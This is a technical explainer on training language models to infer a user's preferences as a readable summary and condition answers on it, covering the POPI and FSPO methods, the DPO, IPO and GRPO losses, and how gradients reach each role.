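# Joint training of preference inference and conditioned generation in shared-parameter language models

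## Inferring a user's preferences and acting on them

A language model can personalise its answers in two steps. It first infers a user's preferences from their history, then writes an answer that takes those preferences into account. Developers can build the steps independently, for instance by asking an off-the-shelf model to summarise the history and pasting the summary into a prompt. They can also train both steps towards one goal, an answer that the user prefers. This usually involves reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes the outputs with higher rewards more likely.

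### One user, from four choices to an answer

In the illustrative example below, an elementary school child asks a model how things work. For each of four questions, the child has seen two explanations and picked one.

| Question | Picked | Passed over |
|---|---|---|
| How are beaches formed? | Waves smash rocks into tiny bits, and the bits pile up as sand | Longshore drift deposits sediment where wave energy falls |
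| Why do we have shadows? | You get in the way of the light, like a hand over a torch | An opaque object occludes incident rays |
| How do plants eat? | Leaves are little kitchens that cook with sunlight | Photosynthesis converts carbon dioxide and water into glucose |
| Why does ice melt? | It goes runny when it warms up, like butter in a pan | Heat supplies the latent energy of fusion |

In *POPI*, a personalisation method developed at the University of Illinois and Amazon, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave one language model four such choices and asked it for a short summary that would apply beyond those examples. For a child, the summary specified "child-centric language and simple definitions", basic examples and analogies, and an informal tone. A second model received this summary and a new question, how a thermostat controls temperature. Its answer described a special helper that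 keeps the house comfy and compared heating and cooling to a seesaw. For an expert, whose summary specified technical accuracy and jargon, the same model explained bimetallic strips and thermistors. Neither model had access to the labels "child" and "expert".

The users in this example are synthetic. They come from ELIX ("Explain Like I'm X"), a dataset that Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) built for *FSPO*, another personalisation method. A language model received a description of a user at one of five education levels, from elementary school to expert, and made that user's choices.

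An answer can suit a user and still be wrong. For example, in the thermostat answer for a middle-school user, the device switches on the heating when the room is too hot. A preference label records which of two answers a person preferred, so it reflects a mistake like this only if that person noticed it.

### Why not one average model, or one model per user

Developers usually fit a model to human judgements by pooling comparisons from many people and learning a single score for each answer. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show that when people disagree, this method ranks answers by their Borda score from voting theory, provided that comparisons are unlimited and each answer's score can be set independently. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. This rule favours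 answers that many people find acceptable over answers that divide people.

Training on comparisons pooled across users can push a model towards an answer that most of them don't like best. Suppose 40% of users rank a simple explanation first, an intermediate one second and a technical one last. Another 40% have the reverse order, and the remaining 20% put the intermediate explanation first and split evenly over the other two. The intermediate explanation then wins 60% of its comparisons and the others win 45% each, so training pushes the model towards the intermediate explanation, even though 80% of users prefer a different one.

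With an even split and no middle group, every comparison comes out at 50%, all the scores are equal, and training favours no answer. The pooled data look the same as data from people with no preference. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person can never separate these two populations, while two per person are enough, under mild conditions, to recover the mix of tastes. Detecting disagreement therefore takes several choices from the same person, and pooling discards the record of who chose what. The ranking result is an idealisation, and practice can be worse because a reward model whose scores all depend on the same limited set of parameters can rank an answer below one that nobody prefers to it.

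Singh and colleagues built such a conflict into one of their datasets, where some users want positive reviews of films and books and others want negative ones. They also tested personalised answers on 50 people, using 11 questions. Participants preferred the personalised answer to the base model's in 68% of comparisons, and to a non-personalised fine-tuned model's in 72%. The study was small and its questions were harmless, on topics such as travel, but it is evidence that the benefit extends beyond simulated users.

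Training a separate model for each user would remove the averaging but take a lot of storage and computation. A model with three billion parameters takes about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so copies for a million users would fill about 6 petabytes, and each copy would need its own training run. Smaller user-specific parts, such as an adapter (a small set of extra weights attached to a common model), reduce the storage but still have to be trained for every new user. The harder problem is the shortage of data. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* that one person's interactions are often too few for meaningful learning.

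A few choices may be enough for a model to identify a user if it has already learned from thousands of others. Singh and colleagues treat each user as a separate small task and train one model to learn new tasks from a few examples, an approach known as meta-learning. They also note that the number of choices limits what a model can infer, since *N* binary choices distinguish at most 2<sup>*N*</sup> kinds of user. Four choices allow 16 kinds, more than the five education levels in ELIX, but eight allow only 256, far fewer than the 1,500 detailed personas in their question-answering dataset, Roleplay.

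### The two roles

Chen and colleagues write the decomposition as two functions. For user *i*, let $s_i$ be the user signals, meaning whatever evidence is available about that person: past choices, conversations or a profile. The inference role maps the signals to a representation of the user's preferences,

$$z_i = f(s_i),$$

and the generation role maps a prompt $x$ and that representation to a response,

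$$y = g(x, z_i).$$

In the thermostat example, $s_i$ is the set of four choices, $z_i$ is the summary, $x$ is the question and $y$ is the answer. When language models produce the summary and the answer, a model with parameters $\phi$ samples the preference summary, $z_i \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid s_i)$, and the generator, a model with parameters $\theta$, samples the response, $y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z_i)$. Here $\pi$ stands for a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs.

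Because $f$ does not take the prompt $x$ as input, the system can write a summary once and reuse it for every question the user asks. This assumes that the user's preferences stay fairly stable from one question to the next. The generator $g$ does not take $s_i$ as input, so its answer cannot draw on anything about the user that the summary leaves out.

Training also needs a set $\mathcal{D}_i$ of choices by the same user to check whether the summary helps. The inference role reads the signals $s_i$, and training scores the outcome on the examples in $\mathcal{D}_i$.

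### Preferences, penalties and updates

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one the user preferred. It is usually written $(x, y_c, y_r)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ is the rejected one. Each row of the table above is a preference pair. So much training data takes this form because people find it easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one or grade one on a scale.

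The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$ and that the probability of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. To fit a reward model, developers adjust $r$ to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))$.

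A model that simply maximised a learned reward would soon drift towards odd outputs on which the reward model is unreliable. A KL penalty holds it back. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from that of a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

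Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model where the reward estimates are accurate, and it preserves variety in the answers. The best policy under this objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, which shows how much $\beta$ matters. At $\beta = 1$, a one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds against its rival by about 2.7. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000. (Halpern and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of this quantity, so in their formulas a larger value means a weaker penalty.)

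Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) rearranges that solution so that developers no longer need a separate reward model. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

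$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

At the start of training, the model is identical to its reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, measured against the reference. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the model could degenerate. Chen and colleagues train both roles with a version of this loss in which the generator also conditions on the summary.

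DPO works on responses that already exist in a dataset. No dataset contains the right preference summary for each user, so the inference role has to propose summaries and learn from how they turn out. The size and direction of each correction come from the advantage, the gap between the reward $R$ that an output earned and some baseline $b$:

$$A = R - b.$$

Training makes an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Without a baseline, a mediocre summary for an easy user could be reinforced more strongly than an excellent one for a difficult user.

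Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in their *DeepSeekMath* paper of 2024, takes its baseline from a group of outputs for the same input. For one user's signals $s$, the model samples $G$ summaries $z_1, \dots, z_G$, which earn rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. In its usual form the method computes

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

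and moves the parameters roughly in the direction $\frac{1}{G}\sum_j A_j \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(z_j \mid s)$. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can shift the probabilities, and normally includes a KL penalty. Suppose four summaries of the child's choices earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 0.4, and the advantages come to about −1.6, 0, 0.8 and 0.8. Training discourages the worst summary, leaves the average one alone and encourages the other two equally. If all four had earned 0.4, there would be nothing to learn from that user on that round.

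### Three meanings of "shared"

Papers on personalisation describe models as "shared" in three different senses, and the differences matter for what training does.

"Shared" often means that one model serves all users, rather than each user having a separate model or adapter. The parameters are the same for every user, and everything specific to a person reaches the model through its input.

It can also mean that the models for the two roles start from the same weights. A developer makes two copies of one pretrained model, assigns a role to each and trains them. An update to $\phi$ doesn't change $\theta$, so their weights diverge during training. Similarly, when two adapters share a frozen base, updating one doesn't change the other, because training changes only the adapters.

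In the strict case, a single set of weights plays both roles, so $\phi = \theta$ throughout, and only the prompt determines whether the model writes a summary or an answer. An update that improves the summaries therefore also changes how the model writes answers, which may make them better or worse. The term "shared weights" is best kept for this case.

POPI uses one pair of models for all its users, and by default starts both from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Because the two models have separate parameters, POPI's results cannot show what happens when updates for one role alter the other. A variant of FSPO does meet the strict definition of shared weights, because the same weights first write a description of the user and then the answer. However, Singh and colleagues trained it on preference pairs rather than with reinforcement learning.

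### Why a readable summary

The definition of $f$ does not require $z$ to be text. Many systems represent a user as a learned vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts until it helps the model predict what the user will like. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) object that such vectors are opaque and tied to the model that produced them. A user cannot read a vector and correct it, and a different model cannot interpret it without further training. A written summary avoids both problems. When Liu and colleagues passed summaries from their own eight-billion-parameter model to various other models, they measured improvements of 0.76% to 8.70%, depending on the task and the receiving model.

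Text summaries also have disadvantages compared with learned vectors. A summary takes up tens or hundreds of tokens (the word fragments that models process) in the generator's input, while a learned vector can take up a single position. Training can adjust the vector directly by gradient descent, but gradients do not pass through the sampling step that produces a summary. Chen and colleagues also raise the privacy concern that, if the generator belongs to another company, that company receives a readable account of the user's preferences.

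A summary can be readable without being good. POPI's summary for the middle-school user lists both basic technical accuracy and a possible lack of technical accuracy in the same line. A user who read the summary could at least delete that line.

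## One preference objective for both roles

To train the inference role and the generation role towards the same goal, developers need a single number that improves when either role does its job better. POPI derives this number from the DPO loss, which measures how well the generator, given a preference summary, separates the answer a user chose from the one they rejected.

### From a generator per user to a summary per user

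Chen and colleagues start from a system that would be too expensive to build, in which every user $i$ has a separate generator $\tilde{\pi}_{\theta_i}(y \mid x)$ with parameters $\theta_i$. Each generator would learn from its user's preference pairs with the ordinary DPO loss. Averaging this loss over each user's pairs and over all $N$ users gives a loss for the whole population.

The next step replaces the $N$ generators with a single one that reads a summary. Wherever the loss had $\tilde{\pi}_{\theta_i}(y \mid x)$, it now has $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z_i)$. Let $u_i(y)$ be the amount by which a response's log-probability under this generator exceeds its log-probability under the reference model:

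$$u_i(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The margin is the difference between this amount for the chosen response and for the rejected one, $\Delta_i = u_i(y_c) - u_i(y_r)$. The summary-augmented DPO loss for one pair is then $\ell_i = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta_i)$. Because the inference role samples its summaries, the same user can get a different one each time, so the full objective also averages over the summaries that the inference role might write:

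$$\mathcal{L}(\phi, \theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{z_i \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid s_i)}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_c, y_r) \sim \mathcal{D}_i}\big[\ell_i\big].$$

The loss depends on the generator's parameters $\theta$, which determine how probable the two responses are, and on the inference role's parameters $\phi$, which determine which summaries the generator is likely to receive. It can fall because the generator uses its summaries better or because the summaries become more useful. The negative loss, $-\ell_i$, also serves as the reward for the summary.

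POPI's objective also includes a KL penalty for the inference role only, $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid s_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\phi_{\text{ref}}}(\cdot \mid s_i))$, which keeps the summaries close to what the untrained model would write. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $0.002\,\beta$ so the penalty and the loss stay on comparable scales when $\beta$ changes.

Replacing the separate generators with a shared one is an approximation. It would be exact only if a short text could express everything about a user that affects which answers they prefer, and the generator responded to that text as a model trained on that user would.

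### A reference model that does not see the summary

The generator conditions on the summary $z_i$, but the reference model in the denominator receives only the prompt. If both received the summary, the loss would start at $\log 2$ for every summary, good or bad, because the two models are identical at the start of training. Because only the generator receives it, the margin measures how adding the summary to the prompt changes the relative likelihood of the two responses.

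Take the child from the thermostat example. Suppose the untrained model gives the simple explanation a log-probability of −200 and the technical one −180. (These numbers are large because a response's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens.) With the summary in the prompt, the log-probabilities become −170 and −190. The simple explanation has gained 30 and the technical one has lost 10, so the margin is 40.

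How much this margin lowers the loss depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.51, and a better summary could still lower it much further. At $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to 0.02, so a better summary would lower it very little.

Chen and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 on ELIX, and 0.01 gave the best results. To measure a win rate, they gave GPT-4o a description of the user and had it compare POPI's answer with one from the base model, which had no information about the user. After they had also trained the generator, the win rate was 54% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 64% at $\beta = 0.01$, each with a margin of error of about 5 points. This difference is substantial for a setting that changes only the scale of the loss, although they describe POPI's performance as consistent across the three values.

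### The IPO variant

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace DPO's weakness with very one-sided preferences to the Bradley-Terry model. If people always pick one response over another, Bradley-Terry can express this only as an infinite gap in reward. The best policy then gives the losing response zero probability, however strong the KL penalty is.

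Small samples can produce the same effect by accident. Someone who would choose response A 80% of the time has about an even chance of choosing it three times in a row, which makes the preference look certain in the data. If each user judges each pair only once, every recorded preference looks certain.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) as a remedy. Its reward for a response is the probability that people prefer that response to a randomly drawn alternative. This probability cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect. IPO also changes how much each improvement is rewarded. On the Bradley-Terry scale, raising a response's chance of winning from 98% to 99% adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to 67%. Under IPO, the first improvement adds one percentage point and the second adds 17.

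IPO's reward depends on how the alternative responses are sampled. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for IPO's best policy in which the reference policy appears separately from the sampling strategy, the rule for choosing which responses people compare. Two developers with the same users and reference model could therefore arrive at different policies because they showed people different alternatives.

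Like DPO, IPO has a version that trains directly on preference pairs. Chen and colleagues personalise it with the same substitution as before, which gives

$$\ell_i' = \left(\Delta_i - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

The factor of one half arises because the derivation counts each comparison in both orders. The target for the margin is $1/\beta$ in one order and 0 in the other, and a squared loss is minimized halfway between them.

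When $\beta = 0.1$ and 80% of users with the same summary choose response A over response B, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 13.9 in favour of A, and the IPO loss is lowest at a margin of 3. If all users with that summary choose A, the best margin is infinite under DPO and 5 under IPO.

Because the target is fixed, a summary can also have too strong an effect. At $\beta = 0.01$ the target is 50. The child's summary, with its margin of 40, has an IPO loss of 100, while a summary with no effect has a loss of 2,500. A summary that produced a margin of 100 would also have an IPO loss of 2,500, although under DPO it would have the lowest loss of the three because its margin is the largest.

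*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out another consequence of measuring against a reference. IPO trains the model to favour the chosen response by a fixed amount more than the reference does. If the reference strongly favours the rejected response, the model can meet this target exactly and still give the rejected response a higher probability. For example, with a target of 50 and a reference that favours the rejected response by 60, a model with zero loss still favours the rejected response by 10.

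On ELIX, the DPO and IPO versions of POPI performed almost identically:

| Loss | Generator | Average summary length (tokens) | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Frozen | 53 | 71.5% | 63.8% |
| IPO | Frozen | 60 | 69.1% | 63.8% |
| DPO | Trained | 53 | 80.1% | 64.0% |
| IPO | Trained | 60 | 80.0% | 64.0% |

Accuracy here is the share of held-out pairs with a positive margin, meaning that the model favours the chosen response more than the base model does without a summary. Like the loss, it measures a shift relative to the base model, so a pair can count as correct even if the rejected response remains more likely.

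The similar results suggest that the approach does not depend on the details of DPO. The choice of loss could still matter, because ELIX is a single dataset of simulated users and a difference of a few points in win rate would fall within the margin of error.

The table also shows that, with DPO, training the generator raised accuracy by almost 9 points but barely changed the win rate. The generator became better at telling apart responses already in the dataset, but the judge preferred the generator's own answers about as often as before.

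### Scoring the answers that the generator writes

Another form of the objective scores those answers directly. The inference role writes a summary, the generator writes a response, and a judge or reward model gives the response a score $R_i(x, y)$ for that particular user. Training then maximises

$$J(\phi, \theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{x,\; z_i \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid s_i),\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z_i)}\big[R_i(x, y)\big],$$

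usually minus KL penalties for one or both roles. This is the reward objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, with a summary added and a separate reward for each user. The penalty on the generator can use a reference model with or without access to the summary. Without access, the generator pays for every change that the summary causes in its answers. With access, it pays only for changes in how it responds to a given summary.

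For the generator alone, the pair-based and judged forms are closely related. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that DPO and KL-penalised reward maximisation have the same best policy when choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and data are unlimited. They argue that a separate reward model can be safer with limited data because, in practice, it underfits and so never learns the infinite reward gaps that cause DPO to overfit.

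For the summary, however, the two forms can disagree. Suppose a summary records that a user dislikes sonnets, and the dataset contains many pairs in which that user chose a haiku over a sonnet. The pair-based loss gives the summary credit for predicting these choices. If the generator would never have written a sonnet, the summary changes none of its poems, and a judge has no reason to score them higher. Conversely, a summary may greatly improve the generator's own answers in a respect that no pair in the dataset tests.

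The judged form needs user-specific scores. The simplest source is a reward model that takes information about the user as an extra input. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for such models, includes two versions of a Bradley-Terry reward model. One takes the question and the user's profile as input, and the other also takes a summary of the user's persona.

*P-GenRM* (2026) describes a more elaborate judge, a language model that infers a persona suited to the situation from a user's history and stated preferences. It turns this persona into a list of criteria and scores each candidate response against them. In a preliminary experiment, the inferred persona was a useful starting point and the user's explicit criteria made the scores more accurate. A system trained with such a judge infers preferences twice, once to write the summary and once to grade the result.

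The judge needs evidence about the user other than the summary under test. If it were given only $z_i$, a response that faithfully followed a summary describing the wrong person would still receive a high score.

Developers have used judges to train each role. *SUMFORU* (2025) trains a generator to summarise product reviews for shoppers with different personas. The system samples several summaries, and a much larger language model acts as the judge, comparing them in pairs and scoring how well each fits the persona. Reinforcement learning then makes the high-scoring summaries more likely. The personas are given in advance, so this trains only the generation role.

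*Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) uses a judge to train preference inference, which the model repeats at each turn of a conversation. Reinforcement learning improved the average alignment of the answers by 22% over supervised fine-tuning alone. The paper's explanation is that a fixed label for every turn is a poor training target, because people often give information about themselves without stating a preference, and in some turns their preferences do not change.

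A judge can also check things that a preference label leaves out, such as correctness. *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for personalised reasoning, grades correctness separately from how well a response meets the user's preferences, and counts a response as good only if it does well on both. The preference grade covers several attributes, such as how much technical jargon the user wants, each weighted by its importance to that user. An explanation that says a thermostat turns on the heating when a room is hot would lose marks for correctness even if its style suited the reader.

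This form takes more compute than the pair-based form because training has to generate a complete response for every score and run a judge on it, whereas the pair-based loss only needs the probabilities of two existing responses. Errors in the judge also become errors in the objective.

### What a low loss implies about the summary

The pair-based loss can be read as the error of a forecast of the user's choice. Let $q$ be a prompt with its two candidate responses, and let $C$ be the response the user chose. Given a summary $z$, the generator implies a probability $P_\theta(C \mid q, z) = \sigma(\beta\Delta_i)$ for this choice. The loss is the average of $-\log P_\theta(C \mid q, z)$, so it is low when the generator gives high probability to the choices users made.

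Now let $P$ denote the true probabilities. $P(C \mid q)$ is how often users in the whole population make a given choice, and $P(C \mid q, z)$ is how often users with summary $z$ make it. Chen and colleagues insert these probabilities into the loss in such a way that they cancel:

$$-\log P_\theta(C \mid q, z) = \log \frac{P(C \mid q, z)}{P_\theta(C \mid q, z)} + \log \frac{1}{P(C \mid q)} - \log \frac{P(C \mid q, z)}{P(C \mid q)}.$$

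Averaging each term gives

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(P(C \mid q, z)\,\|\,P_\theta(C \mid q, z)\big)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{H(C \mid q)}_{\text{constant}} - \underbrace{I(C; z \mid q)}_{\text{information}}.$$

The approximation error is the gap between the generator's forecast and the best possible forecast from the same summary, and it is never negative. The entropy $H(C \mid q)$ measures how unpredictable the choice is for someone who knows nothing about the user, and it depends only on the population and the data. The mutual information $I(C; z \mid q)$ is the average amount by which the summary reduces that unpredictability. With natural logarithms, all three are in nats, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of $\log 2$, or about 0.693 nats.

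The table shows the loss for several combinations of summary and generator when half of users always choose response A and the other half always choose B.

| Case | Approximation error | Constant | Information | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No summary, generator at 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Perfect summary, generator 90% confident in the right choice | 0.105 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.105 |
| Summary right for 80% of users, generator 80% confident in it | 0 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0.500 |
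| Perfect summary, generator ignores it | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Perfect summary, generator 90% confident in the wrong choice | 2.303 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 2.303 |

Even a perfect summary has no effect if the generator does not use it, and it does harm if the generator uses it incorrectly. The loss is 0.693 both when the summary is missing and when the generator does not use it, so the loss alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

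The generator's confidence depends partly on $\beta$. A margin of 40 gives a confidence of 60% at $\beta = 0.01$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.1$. Changing $\beta$ therefore changes the approximation error even if the summary and the generator stay the same.

The information term also has an upper limit, because the inference role receives only the signals $s_i$ and its summary cannot carry more information about a user's future choices than those signals contain. This limit holds only if training scores the summary on pairs that were not among the signals. Otherwise, the inference role could lower the loss by copying the answers into the summary.

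### A hint that works for everyone

A summary affects both the information about the user and the approximation error, so it can lower this loss by correcting a weakness in the generator that has nothing to do with the individual. The decomposition therefore does not establish that training the inference role on this loss makes its summaries more informative about each user.

For example, suppose that every type of user prefers response A to response B with a probability of 0.8, perhaps because A is better organised. The generator initially gives each a probability of 0.5. The constant is 0.500 nats, the approximation error is 0.193 and the loss is 0.693.

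Suppose the inference role writes the same line for every user, such as "This user likes clear, well-organised answers", and this raises the generator's probability for A to 0.8. The approximation error disappears and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.500, although the summary carries no information about the user because everyone has the same one. In the table above, a summary that correctly identified the tastes of 80% of users reduced the loss by the same amount.

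The judged form has the same limitation. If the line about clear answers raises everyone's score from 0.5 to 0.8, the inference role gets a higher reward without having learned anything about any particular user. The line does no harm and may improve the answers, but it is general advice presented as a personal profile. How much this happens in training is a separate question.

Generic hints in the summary help most when the generator is frozen and has not yet learned what most people like, because only the summary can then supply this knowledge. They help less when the generator already matches average preferences.

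The decomposition does support a more limited conclusion. Because the approximation error cannot be negative, the information must be at least the constant minus the loss:

$$I(C; z \mid q) \geq H(C \mid q) - \mathcal{L}.$$

In the example with opposite tastes, a loss of 0.105 means that the summary carries at least 0.588 nats. With the identical hint, the loss equals the constant and the bound is zero. Showing that a summary is personal therefore requires a loss below $H(C \mid q)$, the lowest loss a forecast can achieve without information about the user, rather than just a loss below 0.693.

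Developers do not know this value for real data. They can approximate it by training a generator on the same pairs without any user information, but an imperfectly trained generator will have a higher loss than the best forecast, which makes the summaries look more personal than they are.

A win rate against an untrained base model has a similar problem. In POPI's evaluation, GPT-4o is instructed to consider the quality of an answer as well as its fit to the user, so a generic improvement can also win comparisons. The ELIX summaries are clearly not all generic, since those for the child and the expert call for opposite styles, but the win rate does not show how much of the gain comes from such differences. Singh and colleagues' comparison with a non-personalised fine-tuned model is more informative, because that model had also learned what people generally like.

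Developers can test more directly whether summaries carry information about individual users by swapping them between users and measuring the loss again. With two opposite user types and a generator that is 90% confident, giving each user the other type's summary raises the loss from 0.105 to 2.303. If all users have the identical hint, the swap doesn't change the loss.

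## How the training signal reaches each role

The generator's parameters affect the preference loss directly, but the inference role's parameters affect it only through the summaries the model samples. Training therefore needs a different method for each role, and when the roles share weights, it has to combine the results.

### Why backpropagation stops at the summary

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation. The algorithm works backward from the loss through each step of the computation, calculating how a small change in that step's input would have changed the loss. This produces the gradient, which shows how to adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the loss fastest. The method works only if each step's output changes smoothly with its input.

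Backpropagation cannot get from the response back to the parameters that produced the child's summary, because the model samples each word of the summary. Suppose that, at one point in the summary, the model gives the word "simple" a probability of 40% and "technical" 35%. A small change in the parameters might raise the probability of "simple" to 41%, but the sampled word would either stay the same or change completely. Backpropagation therefore has no small change to trace through the sampling step.

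The average reward changes smoothly with the probability of each summary. Suppose the inference role can write only two summaries, a good one with a reward of −0.313 and a misleading one with a reward of −1.037. If it writes the good one with probability $p$, the average reward is $-1.037 + 0.724p$. Raising $p$ by 0.01 improves the average by about 0.007, even though neither summary has changed. Training can therefore shift probability towards better summaries without calculating how the reward depends on their wording.

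Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, give a general rule for estimating gradients in computations that mix deterministic functions with random draws. They represent the computation as a graph and trace the paths from a parameter to the loss. Backpropagation works as usual along a path of differentiable steps. Where a random draw blocks the path, the rule multiplies the gradient of the draw's log-probability by the losses that come after the draw.

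This second method needs only the value of the reward, so it also works when the reward comes from a non-differentiable judge. However, its gradient estimates are noisy. Schulman and colleagues note that the variance often grows in proportion to the number of sampled variables, which suggests that a long summary is harder to train than a short one. For some continuous quantities, developers can avoid the problem by rewriting the sampled value as a smooth function of the parameters and some independent noise, but this does not work for a choice between words.

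### The two terms of the gradient

With shared weights, one set of parameters $\theta$ determines both which summaries the model writes and what reward each one earns. For one user and one preference pair, let $R_\theta(z) = -\ell = \log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$ be the reward for summary $z$. The expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid s)\, R_\theta(z).$$

Both factors depend on $\theta$, so the product rule gives two sums:

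$$\nabla J = \sum_z R_\theta(z)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(z \mid s) + \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid s)\, \nabla R_\theta(z).$$

Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, both sums are averages over summaries that the model itself writes:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\Big[\underbrace{R_\theta(z)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid s)}_{\text{inference term}} + \underbrace{\nabla R_\theta(z)}_{\text{generation term}}\Big].$$

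The inference term changes how likely the model is to write each summary. The generation term holds the summary fixed and changes how the model responds to it. Schulman and colleagues derive the same two-part formula for any average whose parameters affect both the sampling distribution and the quantity being averaged.

As written, the inference term would make every sampled summary less likely, because all the rewards are negative. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward $R$ corrects this. The probabilities of all summaries add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0, and the subtraction leaves the average update unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the summary. It may depend on the user, the prompt and the preference pair.

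GRPO's group average does not quite meet this condition, because it includes each summary's own reward. If training only subtracted the average, this would be harmless, because it would only scale the expected update by $(G-1)/G$, a reduction of a quarter in a group of four. RLOO avoids this reduction by comparing each output's reward with the average reward of the others.

The generation term needs no sampling trick. For the DPO loss it is

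$$\nabla R_\theta(z) = \beta\, \sigma(-\beta\Delta)\, \big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x, z) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x, z)\big].$$

The reference model contributes no gradient term because its parameters are fixed. The generator's gradient weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, determines how strongly the preference pair raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one.

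Developers can obtain both terms from one expression. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, derive it for models that write a chain of reasoning before their answer:

$$\operatorname{sg}\big(R_\theta(z) - b\big)\, \log \pi_\theta(z \mid s) + R_\theta(z).$$

The sg ("stop gradient") operator makes the software treat the advantage as a fixed number. Leaving it out would multiply the generation term by $1 + \log \pi_\theta(z \mid s)$. For a summary with a log-probability of −50, this factor is −49, which would reverse the generation term and make it 49 times as large.

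### Which term each stage of POPI uses

Chen and colleagues train the two roles in stages, each using one term of the gradient. At each step of stage 1, they pick a user and one of that user's preference pairs, sample eight summaries, and use the frozen generator to compute a reward for each. GRPO then updates the inference role. In stage 2, which is optional, the trained inference role writes a summary and ordinary backpropagation updates the generator.

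| Training | Inference term | Generation term |
|---|---|---|
| POPI, stage 1 | Updates $\phi$ | Not used |
| POPI, stage 2 | Not used | Updates $\theta$ |
| Both roles at once, separate weights | Updates $\phi$ | Updates $\theta$ |
| Both roles at once, shared weights | Updates $\theta$ | Updates $\theta$ |

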